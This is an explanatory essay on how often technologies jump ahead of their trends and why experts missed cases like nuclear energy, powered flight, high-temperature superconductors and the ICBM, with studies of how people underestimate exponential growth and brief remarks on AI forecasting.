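# Why expert communities miss sudden technological change, and what that means for warnings about AI

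## What a discontinuity is and how often one occurs

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines and methods will be able to do, and when. Governments, companies and the public usually get these forecasts from specialists in the field. These specialists have a mixed record. Several famous technologies arrived soon after leading specialists had called them impossible or decades away. Specialists have also doubted many schemes that did fail, and have sometimes promised a technology long before anyone could deliver it.

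People who expect sudden advances in artificial intelligence (AI), or who warn of danger from it, often point to experts who failed to see an earlier breakthrough coming. Skeptics point to predicted breakthroughs that never came. Judging between them requires a record of how abruptly technologies have improved and a separate record of what experts said beforehand.

A *discontinuity* is an advance that puts a measure of performance many years ahead of its past trend. A *capability jump* is a discontinuity in what AI systems can do. An *expert miss* is a recorded expert judgment that gave a low probability or a distant date to something that soon happened. An *overprediction* is the opposite error, in which an expert expected something to come sooner than it did or to be larger than it was.

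### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for discontinuities in the history of technology. It measures them in years of progress at the old rate:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrived. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year when a new device raised it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the device came 95 years early. If a trend grows by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount, the time the old trend would have needed is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and last values, divided by the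 yearly growth rate. The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend and large if it is at least 100. It calls one "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly breaks with an established trend.

Explosives are the extreme case. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500.

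On a straight-line trend, a gain of 1.5 in a thousand years is 0.0015 a year. At that rate, the bomb's gain of about 4,498 would take three million years. On an exponential trend, going from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven more, or about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a figure of around 7,000 years, also on an exponential trend. Its data run from 0.5 in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942, which is slightly slower growth than in the round numbers used here.

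The bomb departs sharply from any reasonable trend. But the two answers differ by a factor of more than five hundred, and the data before 1945 don't settle which curve to use. For jumps of this size, the number of years means little more than "very large".

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of curve. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy as chemical ones for the same mass (Grace 2015, *What's up with nuclear weapons?*), so explosive power per weight was bound to leap. But AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 including the development program, against roughly $10,400 for a ton of TNT (all in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

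### The AI Impacts study

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, private conversations and a cash bounty. For some of these, it looked for a closely related measure with usable data. Many suggestions are missing from the study because the group had not found such data, and around fifty were still unexamined or unfinished when it described its methods. Grace's summary covers 37 trends, while the project's tables list 38. Ten events clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. The sizes below come mainly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which was last substantially revised in 2020.

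| Event | Date | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
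| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
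| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Five more events were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or sparse for the departure to stand out clearly.

Four of the ten events on the list concern speed across the Atlantic. Several were extreme on one dimension but poor on the others. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and the Paris Gun fired small shells inaccurately. In Grace's wider set of trends, the 16 that tracked product features such as ship size, which are desirable but not the main point of the product, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less certain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the study for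 the view that large jumps are rare where people are working hard to improve the measure. The data somewhat support this view, though Grace listed the effect of effort as a question still to investigate.

The group found that penicillin caused no discontinuity in syphilis deaths or cases. It also found no discontinuity of more than ten years in the two AI trends it examined, chess ratings and image recognition. The printing press did change the growth rate of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterward.

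Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large and robust discontinuity, and the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year. The researchers went looking for jumps, so neither figure is a fair estimate for technology at large, and they describe the result as a loose upper bound. Grace also expected errors in the details. She would not have been surprised if the list of robust events changed by one or two, but would have been if it gained or lost more than three.

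The *Great Eastern* shows how much the measured size of a discontinuity can depend on the choice of past trend. The researchers normally treat a trend as linear or exponential. But British warships, which they used to represent ships in general, had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of about 400.

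### A less selective count

A *base rate* is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate one for discontinuities using Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that wasn't compiled with them in mind. He took 50 technologies from it, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the 50 (24%) "big". He assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four in 50, and rounded that to about 10%. He put the yearly chance at about 1% for a technology that has a discontinuity at some point, so the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% a year.

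That matches AI Impacts' yearly figure, but the match is only weak support for either estimate. Sempere assumed the one-third discount, and he counted whole technologies where AI Impacts counted single measures. He also relied on his own impressions, mostly from encyclopedia entries, and suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps. But he also thought the "robust" test excluded some real jumps because they lacked good data, such as the fall in book prices after printing. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his 50 technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. Roughly one technology in ten is a usable starting estimate, though the true rate could be much higher or lower.

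Some scholars doubt that such jumps exist. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, argue that performance improves exponentially in every field over the long run, and that no known result shows a statistically reliable break. They note that when a field moves fast and its records have gaps, two distant data points can look like a leap. AI Impacts ran into this problem with cotton gins. Two obscure machines from the 1700s appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, probably because earlier records are missing. The objection is weaker against the strongest cases. AI Impacts checked that no explosive before the atomic bomb was better than the best one in its data, and the speed records of Atlantic liners before 1909 are dense.

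Small steps are common. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million catalog records of electronic components to track the specification that only the top 1% of products reach. They counted any gain of more than about 26% as a substantial advance, a threshold far short of a century of progress. In 29 capabilities studied closely, 49 of 63 spells of advance (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. Across a wider set of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or about one in nine. Their method somewhat exaggerates how sudden progress is, because it tracks a running record, which moves in steps by construction, and because a missing year can make several years' progress look like one year's.

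The same data were little help in predicting when a step would come. The two researchers tried to predict advances from four facts about a component's past record. Adding twenty indicators of competition and of changes in the products on sale made the forecasts worse.

### How a threshold hides progress

Steady improvement in a technology can produce a sudden jump in a record if the technology must pass a threshold before it counts. The clearest example is the transatlantic flight of 1919. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts the flight's speed at 106 knots, 351 years ahead of the trend in ship speeds.

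Airplanes had become fast gradually. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first airplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Airplanes gained speed and range together for sixteen years, but they couldn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly across the ocean, so all the added speed appeared in the record at once.

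The jump occurred because airplane speed was growing faster than ship speed, but airplanes lacked the range to cross the Atlantic until they were already much faster than ships. A forecaster could have anticipated much of this by plotting the speed and range of airplanes, but not by plotting only Atlantic crossings. Grace makes the same point about the ballistic missile, whose arrival anyone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted.

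Crossing a threshold does not explain every jump. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, but AI Impacts attributes the leap in explosive power to the difference between nuclear and chemical energy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes specific AI abilities that emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily.

### Jumps without surprise, and surprises without a jump

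A jump in a trend need not surprise the people working on it. The 1919 transatlantic flight put travel speed centuries ahead of the trend set by ships, but the *Daily Mail* had already offered a large prize for the crossing, and several teams were preparing to try. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) found no major disagreements among those teams.

The first copper-oxide superconductor, discovered in 1986, was the reverse case. Superconductors carry current without resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists had understood the leading theory to rule this out above about 30 kelvin. The new material worked at around that limit, and it was a ceramic, a class of material where few would have looked. The discovery won a Nobel Prize. But on the temperature chart it was only 26 years ahead of an unclear trend, and Grace did not count it as a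 clear break. The big jump in temperature came a year later from a related material, after the theoretical shock had passed.

Korzekwa thinks the calm of 1919 was unusual. In most of the advances he studied, the relevant experts disagreed right up to the event about what would work. For example, few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. He offered this as an impression, not a tested result, and gave about even odds that at least one of the patterns in his essay was mostly wrong. Even if he is right, disagreement doesn't show that experts missed an advance, because a field can be divided over methods while most of its members expect someone to succeed soon. Identifying expert misses therefore requires evidence of what people said at the time, not just a count of discontinuities.

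### What experts claim, and which experts

Doubts about a technology come in three forms, and a breakthrough does not refute them all equally.

A claim that something is impossible covers every method, including those nobody has thought of yet, so one working example disproves it. Such claims usually rest on a law of nature or a theory, as the supposed 30-kelvin limit did.

"There is no known way to do it" describes what people know now. If someone finds a way later that day, the statement was still true when it was made. It becomes misleading when the speaker or the audience treats it as a forecast. Without a probability or a date attached, it does not count as a case of experts missing a change.

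A forecast of "not before 2050" can be proved right or wrong because it gives a date. But if an expert gave an earlier arrival a 10% chance, one early arrival is only weak evidence against them, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Scoring that expert takes a series of forecasts.

Warnings of harm are harder to score because people may act on them. A *false alarm* is a warning of something that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. If people worked to prevent a disaster and it didn't happen, that alone does not make the warning a false alarm.

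It also matters who makes a forecast. A *domain expert* has professional knowledge of the field in question. For its 2023 survey on AI progress, AI Impacts defined experts as people who had published at six leading venues. It invited everyone it could contact, and 2,778 people, or 15%, took part. Domain experts know the technology well but aren't selected for their skill at prediction. A *superforecaster* is someone selected for a measured record of accurate forecasts, usually on short-term geopolitical questions. Superforecasters may know little about the technology they are judging, and a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to it.

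An *incumbent* is a firm or agency established in a technology that a newer one is about to displace. It often employs some of the best domain experts, but it also has money and staff committed to the older technology, so it has more than technical reasons to doubt the newer one.

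## Ruling out a result because known methods cannot reach it

The true statement that there is no known way to do something can turn into a false forecast. An expert correctly shows that each available method fails. Then the expert, or someone retelling the result, drops the words "by known methods" and concludes that nobody can do it at all.

That claim depends on a further premise, that every method anyone might find later must share the defect that makes the present ones fail. Few experts who make this mistake state the premise, let alone defend it. It was false for nuclear energy, flight, superconductivity and long-range rocketry, and in each case we can identify the assumption that failed.

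### Rutherford and the proton beam

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. In 1932 two of his researchers, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, split lithium nuclei with accelerated protons. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, and newspapers began to predict limitless power. In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that such hopes were "moonshine".

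His objection was that nearly all the protons miss. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, report the figures from a lecture he gave in 1936. Splitting a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electron volts, a unit of energy used for single particles, but only about one proton in 100 million splits one. If each proton carries one million electron volts, the experimenter puts in 100 trillion electron volts for every 17 million released, or about six million times as much. For the energy released to equal the energy put in, one proton in 17 would have to split a nucleus.

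Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators at Berkeley, called this "purely a matter of marksmanship". But better aim could not close such a gap, because nuclei repel protons and a proton fired into a solid loses most of its energy to electrons. Rutherford's argument is still correct for proton beams.

Reports of the speech differ on whether Rutherford limited his dismissal of atomic energy to the methods and knowledge of the time. In the *New York Times* of September 12, he rejected it only "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge. The London *Times* of the same day, quoted in the physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), included no such limit, although the sentences before the remark were about protons. A cable printed a day later in New Zealand, in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), said only that experiments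 had proved the hopes to be moonshine. None of these is a transcript, so his exact words are uncertain. If the New York version is the closest, Rutherford stated the limit himself and other newspapers left it out within two days.

### A reaction that pays for itself

In his calculation, Rutherford assumed that every nuclear reaction needs its own input of energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech and looked for a reaction that would set off the next one. He took Rutherford a scheme in which helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would then split lithium into more helium nuclei. Rutherford knew how rarely such collisions succeed, and Szilard later told a friend that he had been thrown out of Rutherford's office.

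Szilard's better idea used neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered at the Cavendish in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could spread by itself.

Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from one reaction that go on to cause another. A neutron that starts the process leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … reactions. If *k* is below one, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is ten reactions when *k* is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. The energy released is then proportional to the number of neutrons the experimenter supplies, and supplying them may still take more energy than the reactions release. Once *k* reaches one, only the supply of fuel limits the number of reactions.

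If *k* is above one, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. If *k* is two, there are about a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty. A speaker recorded by Web of Stories remembers hearing this calculation in Washington at the end of January 1939. About eighty doublings would be enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium. Even if *k* is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand steps.

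Szilard filed for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he had no element that would sustain one. He was wrong about beryllium, and indium failed too. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, a sign that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two. A month later, Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

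So Szilard had found the flaw in the case against nuclear energy, but he could not tell when, or whether, anyone would find a reaction that would work. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that charged particles looked hopeless, but that a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them would solve the problem. Niels Bohr was less careful when he said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions.

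Pearson calls fission "totally unexpected" in *On the belated discovery of fission* (2015). In four decades of experiments, physicists had seen nuclei throw off only small pieces. Badash and colleagues argue that this is why none of them expected a heavy nucleus to break in half. When news of fission reached Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer "proved" it impossible, using the energy barrier that holds a nucleus together. Within hours he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope and changed his mind.

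Luis Alvarez, who told this story, didn't record the details of the proof. But the barrier is too high only if a large fragment has to escape from a nucleus that keeps its shape. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had already worked out that an absorbed neutron can stretch a uranium nucleus like a drop of liquid, until the electric repulsion between its two ends pushes it apart.

### What Rutherford thought in private

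According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford understood all along that neutrons might release nuclear energy. Jenkin thinks Rutherford deliberately dismissed the idea in public to disguise the prospect of a terrible new weapon and delay it for as long as possible.

Good evidence suggests that Rutherford took the possibility seriously. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defense. In his 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also concludes that he knew what plentiful neutrons could do but knew of no source.

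The evidence for deliberate concealment is weaker. Someone trying to hide the neutron route is unlikely to have described it in a public lecture. Rutherford could also be dismissive in private, as he was after Szilard's visit. It is simpler to suppose that he thought protons were hopeless and neutrons promising but didn't know where the neutrons would come from, which fits both the speech and the lecture.

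In 1922 he had also reassured the chemist Arthur Smithells that if runaway atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". In 1939 Frisch similarly took the existence of uranium deposits as evidence against a chain reaction. But natural deposits are evidence only about arrangements that occur in nature, which don't include stacks of purified uranium and graphite. The premise that uranium deposits had never sustained a chain reaction was also wrong. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a deposit at Oklo in Gabon had done so about two billion years ago.

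### Fermi's ten percent

Enrico Fermi had led the study of neutrons in Rome before he moved to Columbia University in New York. Around the beginning of February 1939, Szilard urged him to keep work on chain reactions secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

The explanation comes from Szilard's posthumous *Reminiscences* (1968). As Szilard remembered it, Fermi told him and the physicist Isidor Rabi that there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and would lead to a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent wasn't remote if it meant they might die of it.

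Fermi's 10% figure therefore rests on one participant's memory, published 29 years after the conversation. Some retellings overstate it as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, when Fermi was giving odds on something nobody had yet measured. The chain reaction did prove possible, but one such outcome does not show that his estimate was unreasonable.

In March, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, two groups at Columbia and one in France measured about two neutrons released for each one absorbed. The modern figure is about 2.5 per fission, so a chain reaction needs at least 40% of them to cause another fission. The rest can escape or be absorbed by other nuclei. Fermi changed his mind, and on December 2, 1942, his team in Chicago ran the first reactor.

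Many physicists still thought a bomb was out of reach, because it seemed to need large amounts of uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. In April 1939 Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that this would take "the entire efforts of a country". A year later in Birmingham, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. Bohr was right that separation was difficult, and the American project cost two billion dollars. But he was wrong to conclude that the difficulty put a bomb out of reach, because a bomb needed much less material than he thought and a government was willing to pay.

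### Newcomb, the Wrights and the weight of wings

Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of his day, argued against the flying machine in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901 and again in *The Independent* on October 22, 1903. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later.

Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. By this argument, the steam-powered models that the engineer Samuel Langley had flown in 1896 gave little reason to expect a machine that could carry a person.

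The geometry is correct, but it doesn't rule out larger aircraft. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster (√2 times the speed). If its shape is equally efficient, it also needs about 41% more power per pound. Newcomb's argument shows that bigger aircraft need better engines, and gasoline engines were improving fast.

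He also assumed that a large machine would be a scaled-up copy of a small one. The Wrights instead stretched cloth over a light wooden frame braced with wire, which gave them 510 square feet of wing for about 750 pounds of aircraft and pilot. Each square foot had to lift only about a pound and a half, so an engine of about 12 horsepower was enough.

Newcomb left open the possibility of flight, writing in 1901 that it would require a new metal or a new force. His strongest statement, in the 1906 essay collection *Side-lights on Astronomy*, rules out long-distance human flight by any combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force". Even with those limits, the claim was false. The Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a gasoline engine, all of which Newcomb knew about. Rutherford had correctly shown that a known method failed, but Newcomb had not tried all the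 combinations of known methods that he ruled out. Collections of failed predictions also attribute to him a line calling flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", which they usually date to 1902 without citing the original source.

Wilbur Wright's own prediction also comes from a later recollection. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he joked at his own expense, saying he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography of the brothers also describes his discouragement but has him say "a thousand years."

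He had good reason to be discouraged. The brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated using published tables and a standard figure for air pressure that was about 50% too high. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested some two hundred wing shapes and made their own tables. The glider they designed from those tables in 1902 flew well. The obstacle had been bad data, which they could correct in a few months.

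### The 30-kelvin limit

The supposed limit on superconductors looked much more like a law of nature. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 in mercury cooled to 4.2 kelvin, and by 1973 they had raised the record only to about 23. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained the effect. Vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, and the pairs move without resistance. When the binding is weak, their theory gives the critical temperature as roughly

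*T* = 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ)

where Θ expresses the frequency of the vibrations as a temperature and λ measures how strongly they bind the electrons. With Θ at 300 kelvin, a λ of 0.3 gives about 12 kelvin and a λ of 0.4 gives about 28.

The formula does not limit the temperature to 30 kelvin. It gives a maximum only if one also assumes a limit on how large Θ and λ can be at the same time. In 1968 William McMillan argued that stronger binding tends to soften the crystal and slow its vibrations, so that Θ falls as λ rises. He extrapolated from known families of materials and estimated maximum temperatures of up to about 40 kelvin for the best of them. But in 1975 Philip Allen and Robert Dynes showed that the full theory has no maximum. The "30-kelvin limit" was a rule of thumb about familiar metals, though many physicists treated it as a consequence of the theory.

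Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM announced the first copper-oxide superconductor in 1986, in a paper whose cautious title began with "Possible". In 1987 a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin, and Grace puts the record temperature at around 125 kelvin by 1988.

Two assumptions had failed. The first was that only crystal vibrations can bind the electrons. Most specialists think something else binds them in the copper oxides, though they disagree about what. The second was that vibrations cannot produce superconductivity far above 30 kelvin. Vibrations bind the electrons in both magnesium diboride, which reached 39 kelvin in 2001, and hydrogen sulfide, which reached 203 kelvin under enormous pressure in 2015.

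### Bush and the intercontinental rocket

Vannevar Bush had directed American military research during the Second World War. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles to a precise target was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". He said he wished Americans would leave it out of their thinking. The quotation is in the published hearings. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, less than twelve years later.

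Bush gave no calculation in that passage, but it's easy to reconstruct one that supports him. The best rocket of 1945 was the German V-2, which weighed about 12.5 tons at launch and carried a one-ton warhead some 200 miles. The speed a rocket can gain is

exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight when the fuel is gone)

The V-2's exhaust speed was roughly 2.1 kilometers per second, and the rocket weighed 3.2 times as much fueled as empty. Its top speed was therefore about 2.1 × ln(3.2), or 2.4 kilometers per second, before losses to gravity and air. A 3,000-mile shot needs nearly 6 kilometers per second. Three stacked rockets of V-2 quality might barely reach that speed, but each stage, including its load, would weigh 12.5 times as much as the load alone, so every ton of bomb would require about 2,000 tons at launch. The bombs of 1945 weighed more than four tons, so the rocket would have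 weighed more than 8,000 tons, compared with about 280 tons for the Soviet missile of 1957.

The calculation shows that nobody could have done it with 1945 equipment. Ruling it out for "many years" also requires assuming that engines, tanks and bombs would not get much lighter for the same performance, but all of them did. The hydrogen bomb also made precision less important, because a much larger explosion can destroy a target from farther away.

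The physics of ballistic flight supports Grace's point that anyone tracking rocket speeds could have foreseen the missile. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when its engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a range of 1,600 miles requires a speed of about 5 kilometers per second at that point. At the best launch angle, the missile then travels over the ground at about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's figure of 7,000. Any ballistic missile able to cross the Atlantic would have to travel at around that speed, far faster than any airplane.

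In 1945 the V-2 already reached about 1.6 kilometers per second, roughly a third of the speed required, and rockets were gaining speed faster than airplanes. Grace was writing with hindsight, and nobody could have told from the trend alone whether a government would pay for such a weapon. But the trend was a reason to keep the missile under review, and Bush had advised the opposite.

### Clarke's two kinds of failure

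The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke discussed several of these cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He called it a failure of nerve when someone has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support, and a failure of imagination when someone reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for vital ones still undiscovered.

Clarke classed the mistakes of Newcomb and Bush as failures of nerve. Experts can avoid such mistakes by finishing the calculation, for example by working out how much engine power a larger airplane needs and how quickly engines are improving. He counted Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy as a failure of imagination. No calculation available in 1933 could have revealed fission, so a careful expert could at most have said what the argument left open.

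The distinction is useful, but it doesn't sort the cases as neatly as Clarke suggests. In his 1936 lecture, Rutherford named the missing fact, a way to produce plenty of slow neutrons using little energy, so he hadn't ruled out its existence. With superconductors, both failures occurred. Nobody knew about the copper oxides, but anyone who had read Allen and Dynes could have known that the theory set no limit at 30 kelvin. The labels are also much easier to apply afterward, because nobody can list undiscovered facts.

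### When an impossibility argument is sound

Experts can show that some things are impossible without examining every proposal. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer consider designs for perpetual motion machines. Such a machine is supposed to run forever and do useful work with no supply of energy. After each full cycle its parts are back where they started, so it holds the same amount of energy as before. Since energy is conserved, a machine that took in no energy during the cycle can't have done any work.

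This argument doesn't depend on how a machine uses wheels, magnets or weights, so it applies equally to machines that nobody has thought of. To refute it, an inventor would have to show that energy isn't conserved, against all the evidence that it is.

The arguments against nuclear power, airplanes and long-range missiles depended on particular equipment. One can test an impossibility claim by asking what would have to change for it to fail. Rutherford's would fail with a different projectile and a self-sustaining reaction, Newcomb's with a lighter frame and a stronger engine, and Bush's with a lighter bomb and a better rocket. None of these changes would have broken a law of physics. It's also worth tracing a supposed law back to its derivation, since the limit in the superconductor case came from an added assumption about materials.

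It also helps to ask whether something similar already happens in nature. The astronomer Arthur Eddington argued in 1920 that stars draw on energy inside atoms. If he was right, releasing that energy on a large scale was possible in principle, however hopeless it looked in a laboratory.

Even a sound argument rules out only what its premises cover. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays warmer than its surroundings. Rutherford and his colleague Frederick Soddy estimated that a gram of radium gave off at least 15,000 calories a year (Kragh, 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). No known chemical process could account for so much heat. Conservation of energy required only that the heat come from somewhere, and Rutherford and Soddy concluded that all atoms contain a vast store of energy.

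## Projecting growth at the wrong rate

Forecasters can accept that a technology works and still expect far too little of it. A common mistake is to assume that it will gain as much next year as last year, when its annual gains are growing.

Suppose a quantity doubles every year and has just risen from 8 to 16. A forecaster who adds another 8 for each year ahead expects 56 in five years, but it will reach 512. Redrawing the line through the two latest readings every year doesn't solve the problem, because each new reading is still a third higher than the line predicted, and each error is twice the size of the last. By AI Impacts' formula, the 512 would count as 57 years ahead of the original straight line, even though the growth rate never changed. A forecaster who projected that rate instead of the yearly gain would have been right.

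### How people extend a curve

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to estimate intuitively its value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. In tests of this kind, often two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct figure.

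Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, restate the result as a formula. If a series really multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people treat a quantity that doubles every year as though it grew by 15% a year. They expect it to double in five years, when it will actually grow 32-fold. Showing them more points from the series did not improve their estimates.

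Presenting growth differently did reduce the errors. A growing population can also be shown as a shrinking amount of land per person, and *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found much smaller errors with falling series. About a quarter of the participants who saw falling numbers extended them correctly. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler and colleagues, 2021) tested 122 people during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that they underestimated growth far less on a logarithmic scale. Every doubling takes up the same height on such a scale, so steady exponential growth is a straight line, and people who habitually extend trends in a straight line get the right answer.

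People also remember past exponential growth as closer to linear than it was. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked participants how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of five days in March 2020. The average answers rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Someone who remembers the recent past this way will see the newest figures as a sudden departure from the trend.

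### Whether expertise helps

Experts make smaller errors of the same kind. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which both groups underestimated the total effect of growth rates above 1%, laypeople by more. Incentives for accuracy made no difference. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes some of the numbers in Bet On It's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*. For growth of 5% a year over 25 years, the correct answer was 238.64% with compounding, while adding 5% twenty-five times gives 125%. About nine in ten participants answered too low, and only 10 to 15% gave an answer between half and double the correct figure.

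*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys run from February to May 2020. The 41 people who contributed to them were infectious disease modelers, who work with exponential growth professionally. One question was how many cases the United States would have reported by the end of the week. In the first four surveys, the group's median forecast was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, the average difference was 2.5%, though errors in opposite directions could have offset each other.

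These modelers probably understood how epidemics grow. Reported cases also depend on how many people get tested, and testing was scarce and changing fast. The error was also small when measured in time. If cases double every three days, a forecast of half the true number is only three days behind. The group's 90% ranges also allowed for higher numbers and contained the reported count in all 13 weeks.

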